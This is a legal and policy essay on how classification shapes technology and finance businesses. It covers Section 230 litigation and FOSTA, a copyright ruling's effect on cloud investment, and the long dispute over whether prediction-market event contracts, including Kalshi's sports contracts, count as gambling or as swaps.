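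A ruling on procedure may turn out to be as important. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability but does not protect a company from being sued. A company that loses the point before trial must therefore usually go through the trial before it can appeal. EFF, the civil liberties group, calls this absurd. The statute gives EFF's view some support, since it provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. If the immunity's main benefit is to end lawsuits before they become expensive, the ruling removes part of that benefit in the country's most important circuit for technology companies.

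Sixteen days later, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states. The settlement totals $17.1 billion according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026), and about $18 billion by other counts. News From The States reports that 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms. If the court approves the settlement, Meta will by default limit teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. It will also stop showing them like counts on their own posts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

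The Oakland judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred the individual plaintiffs' claims over missing time limits and overnight blocks, so the states may have won terms in the settlement that a court would not have ordered. Massachusetts and Nevada both signed, and if the settlement ends their cases, the Supreme Court will probably not decide the two disputes Meta had brought to it. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the suits by individuals and school districts are continuing.

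Congress has done less. In December 2025 Senator Lindsey Graham and nine colleagues from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. At a Commerce Committee hearing in March 2026, senators seemed sceptical of full repeal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

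### The exception for sex trafficking

Congress has cut back the immunity substantially only once. In 2016 the First Circuit held that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified advertising site, from a lawsuit by three young women who said traffickers had sold them through its advertisements when they were minors. In April 2018 the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, opened websites to some civil suits and state prosecutions over trafficking. It also made it a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison, to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

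Craigslist, another classified site, closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA, before the bill became law. It said it could not risk its other services. Federal agents seized Backpage five days before the President signed the bill, but they used older laws.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021). Prosecutors had charged the new crime once, and told the office they had succeeded with racketeering and money-laundering charges. One person had sued for damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the case. The office also found that the market had scattered and some sites had moved their servers abroad, which made evidence harder to get.

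FOSTA changed what a lawful business did but gave victims and prosecutors very little in its first three years. Craigslist's response is not a clear measure of how much Section 230 had mattered to it, because the same Act removed an immunity and created a serious crime, and a site's owners may have feared prison much more than civil suits.

### Did the immunity build the platforms?

Two law professors make the strongest claims for Section 230. Chander argues in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American companies came to dominate the internet because Congress and the courts cut their legal risks in the 1990s, while Europe and Asia kept stricter rules on liability, copyright and privacy. Kosseff argues in his history of the section, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), that sites built on users' posts could not have taken their present form without it.

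Both writers rely mainly on comparing countries, but the United States differed from the others in many ways. Its companies already led the world in chips, personal computers and packaged software before Section 230 was enacted in 1996. Bradford, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), attributes Europe's weakness to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. China is also a difficult case for Chander's argument. Its internet companies are held responsible for what users post and still grew enormous, though they had a home market of more than a billion people and little foreign competition.

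The American copyright rule of 1998 and the similar rule that the European Union adopted in 2000 for all illegal content are a better comparison. The EU's Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024, kept the 2000 rule and added to it.

| | Section 230 | US copyright rule | EU hosting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Most, but not federal crimes or intellectual property | Copyright only | Illegal content of any kind |
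| After a valid complaint | The host may leave the post up | The host must remove it promptly or lose protection | The host must act promptly or lose protection |
| General duty to search for illegal posts | None | None | None |
| A user's means of contesting removal | None | A counter-notice | An appeal to larger platforms, since 2024 |

YouTube became the largest video site in the world under the complaint-based copyright rule. Section 230 gave it no help against the lawsuit that most threatened it, Viacom's billion-dollar claim over copied television programmes. Facebook, YouTube and others also won hundreds of millions of European users under the EU's rule. This is good evidence that large platforms can operate under liability after notice. It is weaker evidence that new platforms can, because these companies were already rich when they reached Europe, and lawsuits do the most damage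 to very small companies.

The copyright rule also supports Judge Wilkinson's warning in *Zeran* that services would remove whatever people complained about. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), examined a sample from more than 100 million removal requests and judged that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. The people who gain most from such requests are usually those being criticized, so Section 230 probably matters more to sites that publish reviews and accusations than to video sites or social networks. It is not essential even for those sites, since Trustpilot, a large review site, started in Denmark.

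### The nearest thing to a measurement

Unlike the evidence above, a study of a copyright ruling measures how a legal category affected an industry. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would store programmes on the company's own machines rather than in a box in the home. Customers would press a button to record a programme, and Cablevision would play it back to them. Studios and television networks sued for copyright infringement. The dispute was about whether the service was more like a home video recorder or an on-demand service that needs a licence. In August 2008 the Second Circuit held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the copy, and that playing it back to that one customer was not a public performance.

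After the ruling, companies that keep customers' files on remote servers could expect less trouble over copyright. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared the change in venture investment in such companies in the United States with the change in Europe, where the ruling did not apply. This comparison removes the effect of anything that moved investment in both places by the same amount. Lerner estimated that the ruling brought American cloud companies between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment over two and a half years.

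The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members benefit from such rulings, paid for the study. That is a reason to examine its design closely, and the design has some weak points. Lehman Brothers failed six weeks after the decision, and the financial crisis may have affected European investors differently. Amazon had begun renting out computing power in 2006, so American cloud companies might have pulled ahead anyway, and subtracting the European trend does not remove the effect of a boom that was mostly American. Formally, the ruling bound only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

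Still, the direction of the result is plausible, and the study's design makes it much better evidence than a list of big American companies. It supports the idea that investors respond when a court decides which old thing a new service resembles. Its dollar figures cannot be applied to Section 230, because it concerned copyright, which Section 230 does not affect. A comparable study of Section 230 would be very hard, because Congress applied the law to the whole country at once, in February 1996, just as investors were starting to pour money into internet businesses.

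## Prediction markets between gambling law and futures law, 1905 to 2024

One appeals court ruling gave companies that stored customers' files a fair idea of which older service the law would compare theirs to, but operators of prediction markets waited much longer for similar guidance. Prediction markets let people buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Professors at the University of Iowa opened the first modern American one in 1988. In 2024, a federal agency was still arguing in court that a contract on an election was gambling.

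### One contract, two uses

A contract that pays $1 if a hurricane hits a stretch of coast this month might trade at 62 cents. The buyer gains 38 cents if the storm hits and loses 62 cents if it misses. The seller puts up the other 38 cents, so the two stakes cover the $1 payout and the exchange takes no risk on the weather. On average, the buyer breaks even if the chance of a hit is 62%. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to make 8 cents a contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 50% has a reason to sell, so people read the price as a probability.

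A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event, because fees distort prices and traders have to tie up their money until the event. The economist Charles Manski also showed that if traders care only about their average winnings and each stakes a fixed budget, a price of 62 cents means only that 62% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 62%. Their average estimate could be anything from 38% to 86%. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that cautious traders stake more the further they disagree with the price, so the price ends up close to the average estimate.

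The same contract can also serve as insurance. *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives the example of a beachfront property owner who would lose rent if a hurricane came ashore. Suppose she would lose $10,000 and buys 10,000 contracts for $6,200. She is down $6,200 whether or not the storm hits, because the payout would cover her lost rent. Exchanging an uncertain loss for a certain cost in this way is called hedging. Someone with no property who buys the same contracts will win $3,800 or lose $6,200, and most people would call that a bet.

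An exchange receives identical orders from hedgers and gamblers, so a law that allows hedging and forbids gambling can't sort contracts by their terms alone. It has to sort them by who mostly buys them or by what events they concern, and American law has tried both.

### When futures were the gamble

Futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, were also once accused of being gambling. Around 1900 the United States had many "bucket shops", where customers bet on grain or share prices without anybody buying grain or shares. An 1887 Illinois law banned places that allowed pretended sales of grain with no intention of delivering it.

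The Chicago Board of Trade, the main grain exchange, sent out its prices by telegraph under contracts meant to keep them from bucket shops. It sued two firms that were using the prices without permission. They mainly argued that the Board itself kept "the greatest of bucket shops", because nobody delivered any grain in at least three-quarters of the trades in its grain pit. One federal appeals court accepted this argument and another rejected it.

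In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Christie Grain Stock* (1905), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes sided with the Board. If A sells 5,000 bushels of May wheat to B, B sells them to C, C to D, and D to A, delivery would send the wheat round in a circle. Instead, the clerks cancel the contracts against each other and the members pay the differences in price. Holmes thought this had the same effect as delivery and did not turn a real contract into a pretended one. He also defended speculation by competent people as "the self-adjustment of society to the probable", and said it evens out prices and helps a country prepare for shortages. He admitted that incompetent people ruined themselves by imitating competent speculators, but thought that simply banning speculation would be harmful and useless.

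Holmes's defence of forecasting fits event contracts well, but his argument about delivery doesn't, since nobody can deliver a hurricane or an election.

Congress then wrote the distinction into statute. The CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008) recounts that the Grain Futures Act of 1922 protected futures trading because farmers, millers and shippers hedged on the exchanges and based their prices on exchange prices. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1923. In 1936 Congress replaced "grain" with "commodity" and renamed the law the Commodity Exchange Act. From 1974 an exchange had to show that each new contract served an economic purpose and was not contrary to the public interest, until Congress dropped that test in 2000 and let exchanges certify their own contracts.

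The clause of the Commodity Exchange Act that matters most for prediction markets generally overrides state gaming and bucket-shop laws for trades on a regulated exchange. Classifying a contract as a future therefore protects it when a state might otherwise prosecute it as a bet.

### Small stakes in Iowa, and a cancelled market at the Pentagon

The Iowa professors ran their early American markets inside the state, whose attorney general had assured them that they were breaking no Iowa law. For the 1992 presidential election they wanted traders from all over the country, so they asked the futures regulator, the CFTC, about their legal position. Its staff replied with a no-action letter based on the market's academic purpose and the fact that the organisers earned nothing. No one could invest more than $500, most people invested $25 or less, and the organisers expected fewer than 1,000 traders.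 A second letter in 1993 added contracts on economic indicators and allowed up to 2,000 traders in some markets.

The staff did not classify the contracts in either letter. They never claimed that the Iowa Electronic Markets fell under the Act, and gave no opinion on whether the markets broke other states' gambling laws. The markets ran on those terms for decades.

A bolder project was shut down in a day. From 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on markets that would forecast political and military instability in the Middle East. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, by Hanson, who helped design the markets, describes the plan. Traders would have made quarterly predictions for each of eight countries, on matters such as economic growth, unrest and American military activity. They could also have bet on combinations of these, such as how moving US troops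 out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. Bets would have been limited to a few tens of dollars.

On 28 July 2003 two senators held a press conference to denounce the project. One was Ron Wyden, who had written Section 230 with Christopher Cox. "Trading on corn futures is real different than trading on terrorism and atrocity futures," he said, according to MSNBC (2003). The Defense Department cancelled the project the next morning. Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks, but the project's website listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea as sample items. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) also described the research as a way to prevent terrorist attacks by predicting them.

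No legal category played a part in this episode, but the episode may have shaped a later category, because seven years afterwards Congress singled out contracts on terrorism, assassination and war.

### Intrade and the request for a safe harbour

Intrade, the best-known commercial prediction market of the 2000s, operated from Dublin. Journalists quoted its prices as odds. In late November 2012, for instance, CBS News' *Feds charge Intrade with allowing illegal bets* reported that Intrade's prices implied a 28.5% chance of "Argo" winning the Oscar for best picture.

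That day the CFTC (2012) sued Intrade and its parent company for selling options to Americans outside a registered exchange. The agency had already ordered the parent to stop in 2005. The charges concerned contracts on gold, currencies, economic statistics and acts of war, not the election contracts for which the site was famous. The agency's head of enforcement said that selling such options was illegal "even if they are called 'prediction' contracts". Within hours Intrade shut out its American customers, the Associated Press (2012) reported. It closed altogether the following March after finding irregularities in its accounts. The CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018) reports that a judge imposed a $3 million penalty that year for 5,503 unlawful contracts.

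Futures law had protected the Chicago exchange, but it drove Intrade out because it protected only trading on a registered exchange. Registration cost far more than a small market could earn.

In May 2008, 22 scholars, including the Nobel laureate economists Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, asked the CFTC for a safe harbour for small prediction markets. It would cover nonprofit markets run by universities, by government agencies and by companies for their own staff, provided nobody put in more than about $2,000 a year. The scholars left out sports and asked Congress to override state gambling laws for the markets covered. Hanson and the Iowa professor who had written to the CFTC were among the signatories and had an interest in the outcome.

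The CFTC published its *Concept Release* the same month and asked the public 24 questions, including what could separate acceptable event contracts from "the functional equivalent of gambling". The agency took no further action.

### The word "gaming"

Congress answered part of the question in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defined a swap to include a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Nearly any event has some such consequence. The Act also let the CFTC prohibit event contracts that it found contrary to the public interest, but only if they involved activity illegal under state or federal law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or something similar that the agency had named in a regulation. The Act did not define gaming, and the clause granting this power mistakenly refers to a section of the Commodity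 Exchange Act that does not exist.

In a Senate exchange printed in the Congressional Record (2010), Senator Dianne Feinstein asked whether the CFTC could treat a contract as gaming if people mostly used it to speculate. Blanche Lincoln, who had led the drafting of that part of the bill, said that this was the intent. She added that contracts on the Super Bowl or the Kentucky Derby "would be used solely for gambling". Her test depended on who buys the contract, like the one Congress had repealed in 2000, but the text Congress passed lists subjects and includes no test based on buyers.

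According to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026), the CFTC's 2011 regulation prohibits any event contract that refers to gaming or the other listed activities, while the statute only lets the agency decide that such contracts are against the public interest. In April 2012 the agency used these powers to stop the exchange Nadex from listing contracts on that year's elections.

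### PredictIt

In 2014 Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked for the same treatment as Iowa. Its market, PredictIt, would let the general public trade on American politics. Each contract would be limited to 5,000 traders and $850 per person, roughly the Iowa limit adjusted for inflation. The CFTC (2014) agreed in a staff letter.

In the letter, the staff had to explain why Wellington could do what Nadex could not. They noted that PredictIt would be small and make no profit, and that the university had never claimed its contracts were useful for hedging, as Nadex had unsuccessfully done. This was odd, because futures trading is usually defended on the grounds that people need it to manage risk, and here the staff counted the absence of that defence in a market's favour. They acknowledged in a footnote that the contracts "could be characterized as swaps", but did not pursue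 the point.

In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, said that the university had broken its terms, and gave PredictIt about six months to close. Traders, academics and the American company that ran the site sued. In July 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that the letter worked like a licence, and that the agency had probably acted unlawfully by withdrawing it without a proper explanation. PredictIt stayed open. The agency had never decided how to classify the contracts, but the market was hard to close because people had relied on the letter for eight years.

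In 2025 CFTC staff removed the 5,000-trader limit, partly out of concern that it "can create distortions in the data", according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*. They also raised the personal limit to match the cap on donations to federal candidates, then $3,500.

### Kalshi's election contracts

Kalshi, a New York company, completed the expensive process of becoming a registered exchange in 2020. In June 2023 it certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. Each contract paid $1 if the prediction was correct, and Kalshi barred candidates, campaign staff and employees of major pollsters from trading. The CFTC opened a review and prohibited the contracts in September.

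The agency reasoned that trading the contracts was gaming, because dictionaries treat gaming as gambling, many state laws define gambling as staking money on a game, contest or uncertain event, and an election is a contest. It also counted the trading as illegal activity, because many states ban bets on elections. Having brought the contracts within the list, the agency found them contrary to the public interest. It thought control of Congress was too loosely tied to anybody's business losses for the contracts to be a good hedge, and it worried that people would vote, or spread false stories, to protect a position.

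Kalshi sued the CFTC, and Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favour in September 2024. She held that gaming means playing games, or playing them for stakes, and that a contract "involves" an activity when the event it pays on relates to that activity. Her best argument was that the agency's reading would leave Congress with no reason to list particular activities in the statute. Everyone who trades an event contract stakes money on an uncertain event, so if trading itself could count as gaming, every event contract would be gaming under many states' definitions. The CFTC answered that it relied only on a narrower definition, staking money on other people's contests. Cobb replied that the agency could not equate gaming with gambling and then count only some gambling. She also pointed out that it had not acted against Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars. She wrote that it was not for her to decide whether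 election trading was a good idea.

The timing probably helped Kalshi, since the Supreme Court had only that June told judges to stop deferring to agencies. An appeals court paused the district judge's ruling within hours of the first trades, then let trading resume on 2 October. Judge Patricia Millett called the question on the merits "close and difficult" (quoted in Lofchie, *DC Circuit Court Denies CFTC's Request for Stay on Election Betting Decision*), but wrote that the CFTC had not shown that waiting for the appeal would cause irreparable harm. In May 2025, under a new administration, the agency dropped the appeal.

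This is the clearest case so far of a label deciding an outcome. A few weeks before an election, a judge's reading of one word made a prohibited product lawful, although the company, the contract and the customers had not changed. The ruling did not protect sports contracts, which do concern games, and the appeals courts took up that dispute in 2026.

Kalshi's co-founder Tarek Mansour told Bloomberg Law (2024)| that election markets were legal in the United States "for the first time in 100 years".

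 That passes over Iowa and PredictIt, though both had only a staff promise to rely on.

### Britain's betting exchange

In Britain the same product developed as a form of gambling. Betfair opened in London in 2000 and let customers bet against one another while it took a commission on their winnings. Its odds carry the same information as contract prices. The 62-cent contract would appear there at odds of about 1.61, so a £62 stake would return about £100 if the event happened. Bookmakers complained that customers who offered odds were acting as unlicensed bookmakers. The government disagreed, and the Gambling Act 2005 created a licence for betting intermediaries. Betfair listed on the London Stock Exchange in 2010 at a value of about £1.4 billion, and its customers staked more than £1 billion on the 2020 American presidential election.

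The gambling label did little harm to prediction markets in Britain because British law licensed gambling under one national regulator. In the United States, the same label brought in up to fifty sets of state law, many of which banned bets on elections. The financial label was harsher in one British case. Binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a market price reaches a stated level, moved from the gambling regulator to the financial one in 2018, and the next year the financial regulator banned their sale to ordinary consumers. The comparison between the two countries is loose, since Britain had allowed betting shops since 1961 and its public was used to them. It still shows that a prediction market can grow when it is classed as gambling, and that the rules attached to the label matter more than the label itself.

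### Are the prices any good?

The scholars who wanted a safe harbour argued, mostly with evidence from the Iowa markets, that markets produce useful forecasts. Across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, Iowa's prices in the final week missed the candidates' vote shares by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the last Gallup poll. In 2008, Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz, who worked on the Iowa markets, published a comparison of the prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and its advantage was clearest more than 100 days before the vote.

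The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that this comparison was unfair to the polls. A poll in June measures opinion in June, and early leads usually shrink. After they adjusted old polls for this, the polls predicted better than the Iowa prices did. The objection is good, but Berg and her colleagues had still shown that the market beat the raw poll numbers that newspapers print. Five elections are also a very small sample, even with many polls, because the polls within one campaign tend to be wrong in the same direction.

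The legal limits weakened the evidence on whether prediction market prices were accurate. Testing a price of 62 cents means collecting many contracts that traded near it and checking whether about 62% paid out. That takes hundreds of contracts, and according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), registered exchanges listed an average of about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020. The stake limits also kept informed traders from correcting wrong prices, since someone who had put $850 into a PredictIt contract could buy no more of it, however low its price fell.

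Small stakes may have reduced accuracy less than this suggests. In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one over a season of American football and found no significant difference between their forecasts. Large stakes can also distort prices. Two weeks before the 2012 election, a single Intrade trader began betting heavily on Mitt Romney. He lost about $4 million, and his bets may have held up the price that others were using as a forecast.

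Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University compared more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 election campaign. They found that prices pointed to the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, with its $850 limit, 78% on Kalshi, and 67% on Polymarket, an offshore exchange with far more money on it. Prices for the same contract also differed between exchanges, though such differences should not last long where traders can buy on one and sell on another. The three exchanges listed different sets of questions, so Polymarket's lower accuracy may be partly because its questions were harder.

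## Bets or swaps: the fight over sports contracts, 2025 and 2026

In 2024, while defending its election contracts, Kalshi told the federal appeals court in Washington that a contract involves gaming if it depends on a game. It gave the result of a sporting event as the classic example, and added that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". In January 2025 Kalshi began selling contracts on sporting events.

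Kalshi did not need permission to sell sports contracts, because an exchange licensed by the CFTC can certify in writing that a new contract complies with the law and open trading on the next business day. The agency may then spend 90 days reviewing a contract that involves gaming, and may ban it, but the CFTC never opened a review of Kalshi's sports contracts. A competitor had started selling similar contracts in December 2024.

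Kalshi's customers could trade on who would win the Super Bowl, which song would open its halftime show, or whether a team would win by more than a stated number of points. They could also combine several predictions into one contract that paid only if all of them came true, which bookmakers call a parlay. Kalshi's advertisements promised "legal sports betting" throughout the country. According to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), sports accounted for over 90% of its trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue.

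State gambling regulators told Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts. In March 2025, Nevada's regulator wrote that Kalshi was running an unlicensed sports pool and threatened civil or criminal action. New Jersey, whose constitution restricts betting on college sports, ordered Kalshi to void the bets it had already taken. Kalshi sued both states, and later Ohio and Tennessee, and asked for preliminary injunctions.

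### What depends on the word "swap"

The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a licensed exchange. If a sports contract is a swap, Kalshi can argue that only the CFTC regulates it and that Kalshi can sell it in every state. If it is a bet, Kalshi needs a licence in each state that grants them, and must pay that state's gambling taxes and follow its age limits. Nearly 40 states had legalised some form of sports betting by July 2025. In the rest, Kalshi could not lawfully sell a contract that counted as a bet.

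The Act forbids ordinary people to enter into a swap except on a licensed exchange. If a $20 bet on a football game is a swap, a person who places it at a casino is breaking federal law.

### The Third Circuit: a swap, and out of New Jersey's reach

On 6 April 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi by two votes to one in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*. Judge Porter read the definition of a swap literally. He reasoned that the result of a game can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local businesses, and that the Act requires only a "potential" economic consequence. When New Jersey objected that bingo and ping-pong matches would become swaps too, he replied that Congress had let the CFTC and the securities regulator define swaps further, so they could deal with such cases.

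Porter then turned to federal preemption, where the result may depend on how a court defines the field that Congress has occupied. He defined it as trading on licensed exchanges, which left state gambling laws in force everywhere else. He also thought that letting each state ban contracts would bring back the patchwork of rules that Congress had tried to end in 1974.

Judge Jane Roth dissented. She had opened Kalshi's page for a game between the Carolina Panthers and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers and found she could bet on the winner, the margin, the combined score and whether a particular player would score. She considered these nearly identical to the bets an online bookmaker sells, and thought the majority had let Kalshi turn gambling into futures trading by "alchemy".

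She conceded that a plain reading of the definition seemed to cover the contracts, but left that question open. She relied instead on the presumption that Congress does not displace a traditional state power, such as control of gambling, unless it makes that purpose clear. She also cited the CFTC's 2011 regulation forbidding exchanges to list contracts that involve gaming, and reasoned that New Jersey could hardly be obstructing federal policy by banning something a federal rule already banned.

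Roth quoted Senator Blanche Lincoln's 2010 statement that contracts on the Super Bowl would serve only for gambling. But the court's list of counsel shows that Lincoln was one of seven former members of Congress who filed a brief supporting Kalshi. She may not have changed her mind about sports contracts, since she could dislike them and still think the CFTC should decide whether to allow them.

### The Ninth Circuit: a bet under another name

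Three judges in San Francisco ruled for Nevada on 28 August. Judge Ryan Nelson agreed with the Third Circuit that "exclusive" jurisdiction over swaps on a licensed exchange shuts the states out, but he held that Kalshi's sports contracts were probably not swaps.

He began with ordinary usage, in which the World Series is an event but the Dodgers winning it is not. Dictionaries that give "outcome" as a meaning of "event" mark it as archaic or rare. He also noted that the rest of the swap definition mostly covers interest rates, currencies, securities and similar financial measures, and that the contracts created risk for ordinary customers where none had existed.

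Nelson also argued that Kalshi's reading would turn the bets at every casino into swaps, which would make those bets illegal. It would give a financial regulator control of sports betting, which states and tribes had long governed and on which Americans wagered almost $150 billion in 2024. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of that size needs clear authority from Congress, and Nelson did not find it in the definitions section of a law about Wall Street.

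Kalshi replied that, unlike a bookmaker, it does not set the odds, take the other side of a bet or profit when customers lose. Nelson answered that the definition of a swap does not depend on any of this. He also noted that an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades against customers.

The 2011 regulation gave the court a separate ground, because it provides that an exchange "shall not list" gaming contracts. Kalshi and the CFTC had argued that these contracts were allowed until the agency acted against them. Nelson reasoned that if Kalshi certified a contract that paid out on somebody's death and the CFTC did nothing, nobody would conclude that the states had lost their power to regulate life insurance.

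Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with the result but had a doubt. In 2010 Congress wrote that the CFTC "may" find gaming contracts contrary to the public interest, which suggests that Congress expected some of them to be lawful unless the agency objected. He left the question open because the 2011 regulation already banned gaming contracts.

### The Sixth Circuit: state law applies either way

A federal judge in Tennessee stopped the state from enforcing its gambling law against Kalshi, but a federal judge in Ohio, in the same circuit, refused to stop Ohio from enforcing its own. *The Alchemy Opinion* quotes the Ohio judge's reasoning that the weather and energy costs affect commodity prices, but the points scored in a game between the Huskies and the Bobcats do not.

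On 25 September 2026, in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler*, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit unanimously ruled for Ohio and Tennessee. It held that Kalshi had not shown its sports contracts to be swaps and that, even if they were, the Commodity Exchange Act would not displace the states' gambling laws.

| | Third Circuit | Ninth Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sports contract a swap? | Yes | Probably not | Not shown |
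| If it is a swap on a licensed exchange, does state gambling law give way? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the state act against Kalshi during the lawsuit? | New Jersey cannot | Nevada can | Ohio and Tennessee can |

Whether sports contracts are bets or swaps decides the case in the Third and Ninth Circuits but not in the Sixth, where Kalshi would have to win on two questions.

All three rulings are about preliminary injunctions, and the courts applied slightly different tests. In the Third Circuit, Kalshi needed a chance of winning "significantly better than negligible", which can be below 50%. I doubt this explains the split, because Porter stated outright that the contracts are swaps.

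### One contract, word by word

Judge Roth could have bought a contract that pays if Carolina beats Tampa Bay. Under the part of the definition Kalshi relied on, a swap is a contract whose payment depends on whether, or to what extent, "an event or contingency" occurs, and that event or contingency must be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

The payment depends on whether Carolina wins. Under the Third Circuit's reading, a Carolina win is an event because it is something that happens. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, the game is the event and a Carolina win is only its outcome, so a contract on whether snow will cancel the game might qualify as a swap, but one on the score would not.

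The word "contingency" poses a problem for the Ninth Circuit's opinion. The opinion quotes a dictionary that defines a contingency as something liable to happen as a "result of something else", and a win fits that definition because it is the result of a game. The judges spent several pages on "event" but hardly discussed "contingency".

The argument on economic consequence was stronger. The Third Circuit accepted that a win can matter to sponsors and broadcasters. But Kalshi itself argued that almost every event has a potential economic consequence. On that reading, the condition would have little effect in the statute. The Ninth Circuit required the consequence to be inherent in the event, not something that might follow later. Judge Lee's example of a later consequence was that some fans might drink more beer after the New York Mets lose one of the 162 games in a season.

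The narrow reading also makes it hard to draw a line, because a championship final is worth a great deal of money to the clubs and cities involved. Lee allowed that "some unique sports events" might qualify. Kalshi's election contracts, which Nevada also wants to stop, will be another test. The Ninth Circuit sent the question of those contracts back to the trial judge. An election's winner is an outcome in the same sense as a game's winner, but an election has far larger economic consequences. If the distinction between an event and its outcome is enough by itself to exclude a contract, the election contracts that Kalshi won the right to sell in 2024 are not swaps either.

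### The CFTC changes sides

In June 2024 the CFTC proposed a rule that would have specified which event contracts involve gaming and barred them from exchanges. In February 2026, under the new administration, the CFTC (2026) withdrew the proposal, saying it wanted to reconsider in light of what state regulators were doing.

By then the agency had begun to oppose the states. Lofchie's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law* describes how it told the Sixth Circuit that sports contracts are swaps and that states cannot apply their gambling laws to them. The agency also sued states itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

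In June 2026, the CFTC proposed amending its 2011 regulation and adding an appendix on event contracts, as Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026) explains. (Mayer Brown represents Nevada against Kalshi.) The proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, would define gaming for the first time, and the definition covers contracts on who wins a game. But gaming contracts would no longer be banned automatically, because the agency would first have to apply a public interest test with several factors, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming, Draws Line on Micro-Bets*. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations* reported that contracts on final scores, winning margins and a player's statistics for a game or a season would generally pass, while contracts on a single play would not.

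On 9 October the CFTC issued an interim rule excluding sportsbook wagers and casino games from the definition of a swap, which it described as its "longstanding position" (Newsroom America, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 October (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*). The agency also asked for comments on a proposed rule that would count certain event contracts as swaps (announcement reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). According to VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026), the two rules together mean that a wager at a sportsbook is not a swap but a sports contract on an exchange is.

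By making the category depend on the seller, the CFTC's approach answers the objection that Kalshi's reading would make everyone who bets at a casino a criminal. A customer who backs the Las Vegas Raiders to win by more than 7.5 points would hold a bet if she bought it from Caesars and a swap if she bought it on Kalshi, though the payout would be of the same kind. The Ninth Circuit had already noted that the Act excludes some deals because of who the other party is, such as a Federal Reserve Bank, and that casinos are not among the parties listed. The CFTC's best reply is that Congress expressly allowed it to define swaps further. A court might give a rule made under that power more weight than an agency's ordinary reading of a statute.

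On 4 December the CFTC approved the final version of the June proposal (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)). The rule sets out how the agency will judge contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism or unlawful acts. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so the 2011 ban will stay in force until at least February 2027.

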